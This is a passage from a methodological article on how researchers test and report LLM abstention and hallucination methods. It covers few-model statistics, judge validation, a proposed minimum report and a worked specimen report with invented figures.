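In the example, this leaves five values with an average of 2 points and an interval of −2.2 to 6.2, so the method may not help on a new dataset. A sign test across datasets needs at least six datasets, all favouring the same method, to give a *p*-value below 0.05. Similar datasets provide less evidence, so three sets of short trivia questions provide little evidence about medical or legal questions.

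To claim that the result holds for new models, the researcher instead averages over datasets and keeps one value per model. The researcher should group related models first. Moon's 12 checkpoints come from four training recipes, two of which are nearly the same, so they are closer to three or four independent models than to 12.

Standard corrections for grouped data are also unreliable with few groups. According to *GYROval*, tests at the 5% level that treat models as groups give false positives 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptive. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used three models and could not estimate the variation between them precisely. Its estimate of the variance in how strictly they rated language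 learners' replies was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

A significant result for one combination of models may even reverse for another. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had different models judge the same medical answers. By one judge's ratings, the answers recommended seeking medical care significantly more often when the patient's message lacked detail, and by another's, significantly less often.

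## What should be reported so that results can be compared?

Readers need the underlying numbers to check a claim about an abstention method, but papers often omit them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from six major conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share may differ for papers that introduce methods.

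*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examined 29 papers on whether language models can screen research articles for literature reviews. Seven gave an interval, a standard error or a standard deviation, and seven gave full confusion matrices, which count right and wrong decisions separately for relevant and irrelevant articles. The 29 papers were a convenience sample, and one person extracted the data.

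Raw counts let readers apply their own priorities. In one set of 9,695 articles that Madeyski and his co-authors reanalysed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, at 94.4%, but missed 63% of the relevant articles. GPT-4o was less accurate, at 81.7%, but missed only 6%. Someone choosing a model for a literature review by accuracy alone would have chosen the wrong one.

Differing definitions also make results hard to compare. Kim and colleagues audited 91 hallucination papers and found that only 23% distinguish detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. When they tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, the detection methods flagged openly uncertain replies more often than confident errors. Counting hedged replies as wrong answers can therefore make a confidence score look better at catching confident errors than it is.

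In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 studies of uncertainty in generated text, the papers closest to abstention research. An automated judge graded the answers in 61 of them, but only 14 of those 61 compared the judge with people. In seven papers, Ilia and Aziz could not identify the judge. In their own tests, the confidence score that ranked first of seven under human grading often ranked between fourth and sixth under a poor judge.

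Basic settings are often missing as well. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. They used shared databases, so they may have counted a setting as missing when a paper gave it only in an appendix.

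### A minimum report

The following items would let a reader check most claims about an abstention method.

| Item | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Counts of correct, wrong, abstaining and invalid replies, with and without the method | The hallucination rate with any denominator, and the score at any penalty for wrong answers |
| A transition table showing how the grades changed | How many right answers the method lost, and how many wrong ones it withheld or corrected |
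| Coverage and selective risk with 95% intervals, and the number of questions and groups | How much sampling noise could have affected each rate |
| Risk at matched coverage for random abstention and for a tuned confidence threshold | How much of the gain comes from answering less, and how much a simpler method would achieve |
| Which questions the researcher used to choose the threshold | Whether the test grades influenced the choice |
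| The number of settings tried for each method | How much a lucky search could have added |
| The judge's errors on a random sample of human-labelled replies, for each method | Corrected error rates and their margins |
| The result of every training run | How much the result depends on the random seed |
| A file of results for each question | Paired tests, other metrics and results for subsets |

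The report also has to state which replies the judge counts as abstentions. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that steered five models towards abstaining. Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of its replies, but 60% of all its replies contained both an abstention and an attempted answer. Its abstention rate is 88% if these mixed replies count as abstentions and 28% if they don't.

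*Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a study of extracting clauses from contracts, is a good example of how to report a rate. The system answered 1,335 of the 2,938 questions that had no annotated answer. The paper gives this as 45.4%, with an interval of 43.3% to 47.9% from resampling whole contracts. Because the paper also gives the counts, a reader can calculate that treating the questions as independent would have produced a narrower interval, 43.6% to 47.2%.

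If the method uses a confidence score, the report should include a trivial score for comparison, such as answer length. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors for objects that a model had wrongly mentioned in an image caption. A word's relative position in the caption, which requires no access to the image or the model, had an average AUROC of 80.5% over six models. Five of the seven detectors did worse, and the best reached 81.3%.

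The per-question file can be simple. The library Chandrahas describes needs a question identifier, the model's name and a score, with optional columns for the subset and the repeat number. An abstention study should also record the confidence score, the training run, the question's group and whether the model answered. If abstentions and wrong answers both earn zero, a reader can't tell them apart from the score alone.

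### A specimen report

Suppose a researcher trains a model to abstain and compares it with the original model, which answers only when its confidence is above a cutoff. The researcher tunes both methods on 1,000 questions and tests them on 1,000 other, independent questions, with no invalid replies. The researcher then sets the final cutoff so that both models answer the same number of test questions, which doesn't require the test grades.

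| | Original model | Random abstention | Tuned threshold | Abstention training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 560 | 397 | 476 | 500 |
| Wrong | 400 | 283 | 204 | 180 |
| Abstained | 40 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Coverage | 96% | 68% | 68% | 68% (65% to 71%) |
| Selective risk | 41.7% (38.6% to 44.8%) | 41.7% | 30.0% (26.7% to 33.5%) | 26.5% (23.3% to 29.9%) |
| Settings tried | none | none | 12 | 12 |
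| Judge's errors in 200 labelled answers | not checked | not checked | 3 wrong answers passed, 4 correct ones failed | 2 wrong answers passed, 4 correct ones failed |

The transition table compares the original model with the trained one.

| Original reply | Now correct | Now wrong | Now abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (560) | 470 | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong (400) | 28 | 155 | 217 |
| Abstained (40) | 2 | 5 | 33 |

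The researcher adds that there were 74 questions that only the threshold system answered wrongly and 50 that only the trained model did. These figures come from the first of three training runs, which the researcher had chosen in advance as the main result. The trained model's lead over the threshold system was 3.5, 1.9 and 4.1 points in the three runs.

Readers can now compare the headline reduction with what simpler methods achieve. Training reduced wrong answers by 220, from 400 to 180. Random abstention at the same coverage would have removed about 117, and the tuned threshold removed 196. Training therefore removed 24 more wrong answers than the tuned threshold.

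The transition table shows where those 24 come from. The trained model withheld 217 of the original model's wrong answers and the threshold withheld 196, which accounts for 21. The other 3 come from changed answers, because training corrected 28 errors but added 25 new ones.

The method also reduced the number of correct answers by 60. A user who gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts more than about 0.27 points for a wrong one would still prefer the trained model to the original.

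The study shows that the method beats random abstention by a wide margin, but it doesn't establish that the method beats the threshold. The 3.5-point gap over the threshold has a paired interval from 0.3 to 6.7 and a sign-test p-value of 0.04, but these figures don't account for the judge's errors. Correcting for those errors gives a gap of 4.0 points, with an interval from about −1 to 9, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

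### Extra items for a calibration claim

A paper that also claims better calibration should state:

- the estimator, such as ordinary or debiased ECE
- the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or equal numbers of answers
- an interval suited to small errors, or the ECE that a perfectly calibrated system would have on the same test
- whether the figure covers all questions or only those the model answered.

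For the invented study, the entry might read: "ECE was 6.0 points on 1,000 forced answers, with 15 equal-mass bins. A simulated, perfectly calibrated system averaged 4.4 points and reached 6.0 in 3% of simulations." Readers could then see that there is some evidence of miscalibration, but that noise alone would produce most of the 6.0 points. If the per-question file includes the stated confidences, others can recompute ECE with different bins.

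### What existing proposals leave out

Several existing proposals cover parts of this report, but none of those below covers all of it.

Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and groups, standard errors, and paired differences with confidence intervals. Miller's tables also include the correlation between two models' scores, so a reader can calculate the paired standard error without the per-question results. The recommendations don't cover abstention, tuning or judges.

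The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has an item on statistical significance. According to the guidelines reprinted in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), authors should answer "Yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should also state how they calculated the error bars and which source of variation these capture. The item is useful, but error bars over three seeds can earn a "Yes" even if the test has only 50 questions. It also doesn't require authors to compare methods at matched coverage or report how many settings they tried.

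Moon recommends reporting how often the model abstains, whether its decisions respond to a stated threshold, and which questions it answers. A model can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 appeared to apply the threshold to a probability that Moon supplied, but the threshold hardly changed how often they abstained when they had to judge their own answers. Moon also recommends checking the main comparisons with a second, validated way of coding abstentions. The three recommended measures don't cover the amount of tuning or the variation between training runs.

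Madeyski and colleagues recommend reporting full confusion matrices, the number of invalid outputs, the weight given to each kind of error, and the prompts and code. Their matrix has two possible decisions, and if the model can't classify an article, they count it as one for a person to check. A chatbot's abstention doesn't always lead to a human check, so an abstention study needs a separate column for abstentions. Their recommendations don't include reporting how many settings the researcher tried.

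Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, sets a minimum standard for testing language models on software engineering tasks. It includes average performance, variation across repeated runs, a confidence interval and the model's configuration. In Ortin's main example, the interval comes from running the same programming problems 100 times, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty from choosing those problems.

Official guidance is recent and mostly general. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators to validate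 automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and to record any changes they make to prompts or grading rules, the reasons for them, and their effect on the results. Following this advice would supply two of the items that papers most often leave out, but the document does not cover how to interpret results.

Claims that two methods perform equally well should also state a margin, meaning the largest difference that still counts as equal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, and distinguishes margins set in advance from numbers that only describe the result afterwards. It concludes that the sources lack a reporting standard, but does not call any of the claims false.

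### Whether checklists change practice

There is little direct evidence that checklists improve reporting. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work and have not been widely adopted. They have a reason to emphasise these problems, because they propose an alternative that fills in most fields automatically from existing records. Bean's review doesn't show whether checklists help, because its 16.0% figure combines several conferences and years rather than comparing papers from before and after a checklist was introduced.

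Medical journals have stricter reporting requirements than most machine learning venues. Madeyski and his co-authors note that many require a completed PRISMA checklist, a standard reporting form, with every systematic review. They recommend that software engineering journals do something similar and require full confusion matrices with each submission. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a "Yes" on a form, because an editor can see whether the file is there. For abstention studies, the most useful requirement would probably be a file of per-question results, since readers can calculate most of the other results from it.

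### Objections to reporting rules

Most of the minimum report needs no new experiments, because the researcher already has the graded replies, and Chandrahas's library turns them into a paired comparison with a single command. Human labels, repeated training and a tuned baseline take more time. In the specimen, labelling all 1,360 answers from the two systems would take about 23 hours at a minute each. That is a lot for a student project, but not much compared with training a model three times.

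Researchers can also limit the cost by deciding in advance how precise the result needs to be. Ortin recommends repeating a test until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out, and an abstention study could add questions in the same way. But researchers have to base the decision to stop on the width of the interval, not on whether the p-value has fallen below 0.05, because repeatedly checking for significance produces more false positives. A group that can afford only one training run can still report it as one run and limit its claim to that model.

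Publishing every question and reply also creates a risk that future models will train on them. NAAIMES notes that keeping benchmark questions or answers private reduces this risk. Researchers can publish question identifiers, grades and confidence scores without the text, though outsiders then can't check the grading.

Exploratory papers should not be exempt from reporting the basic counts, which don't restrict what a researcher can try. Requiring a fixed plan for every early experiment, however, would discourage useful work, because early experiments need freedom to change direction. Moon offers a reasonable compromise by labelling analyses added after the main results as exploratory and giving no p-values for them. But Moon still gives 95% intervals, and readers can treat an interval that excludes zero as a significant result. The label therefore matters more than the missing p-value, and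 it should also appear wherever the paper summarises the finding.

Madeyski and his co-authors object that if a model has classified every article in a particular literature review, an interval for that review is meaningless because there is no sampling error. The same argument would apply to a paper that claims only to describe a model's replies to 1,000 fixed questions. But most papers on abstention make claims about questions that users will ask in future, and Madeyski and his co-authors accept intervals for claims that one model is generally better than another. In AI 800-3, also published in 2026, NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from "generalized accuracy", and uses a regression model to estimate generalized accuracy and its uncertainty.

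When an effect is large, a significance test is often unnecessary to rule out sampling noise. In the specimen, the fall from 400 wrong answers to 180 is clearly real without a p-value. But random abstention would have produced more than half of that fall, and a significance test on the two counts would not have revealed this. A paper with an effect this large could reasonably leave out the test, but it would still need the comparison at matched coverage.
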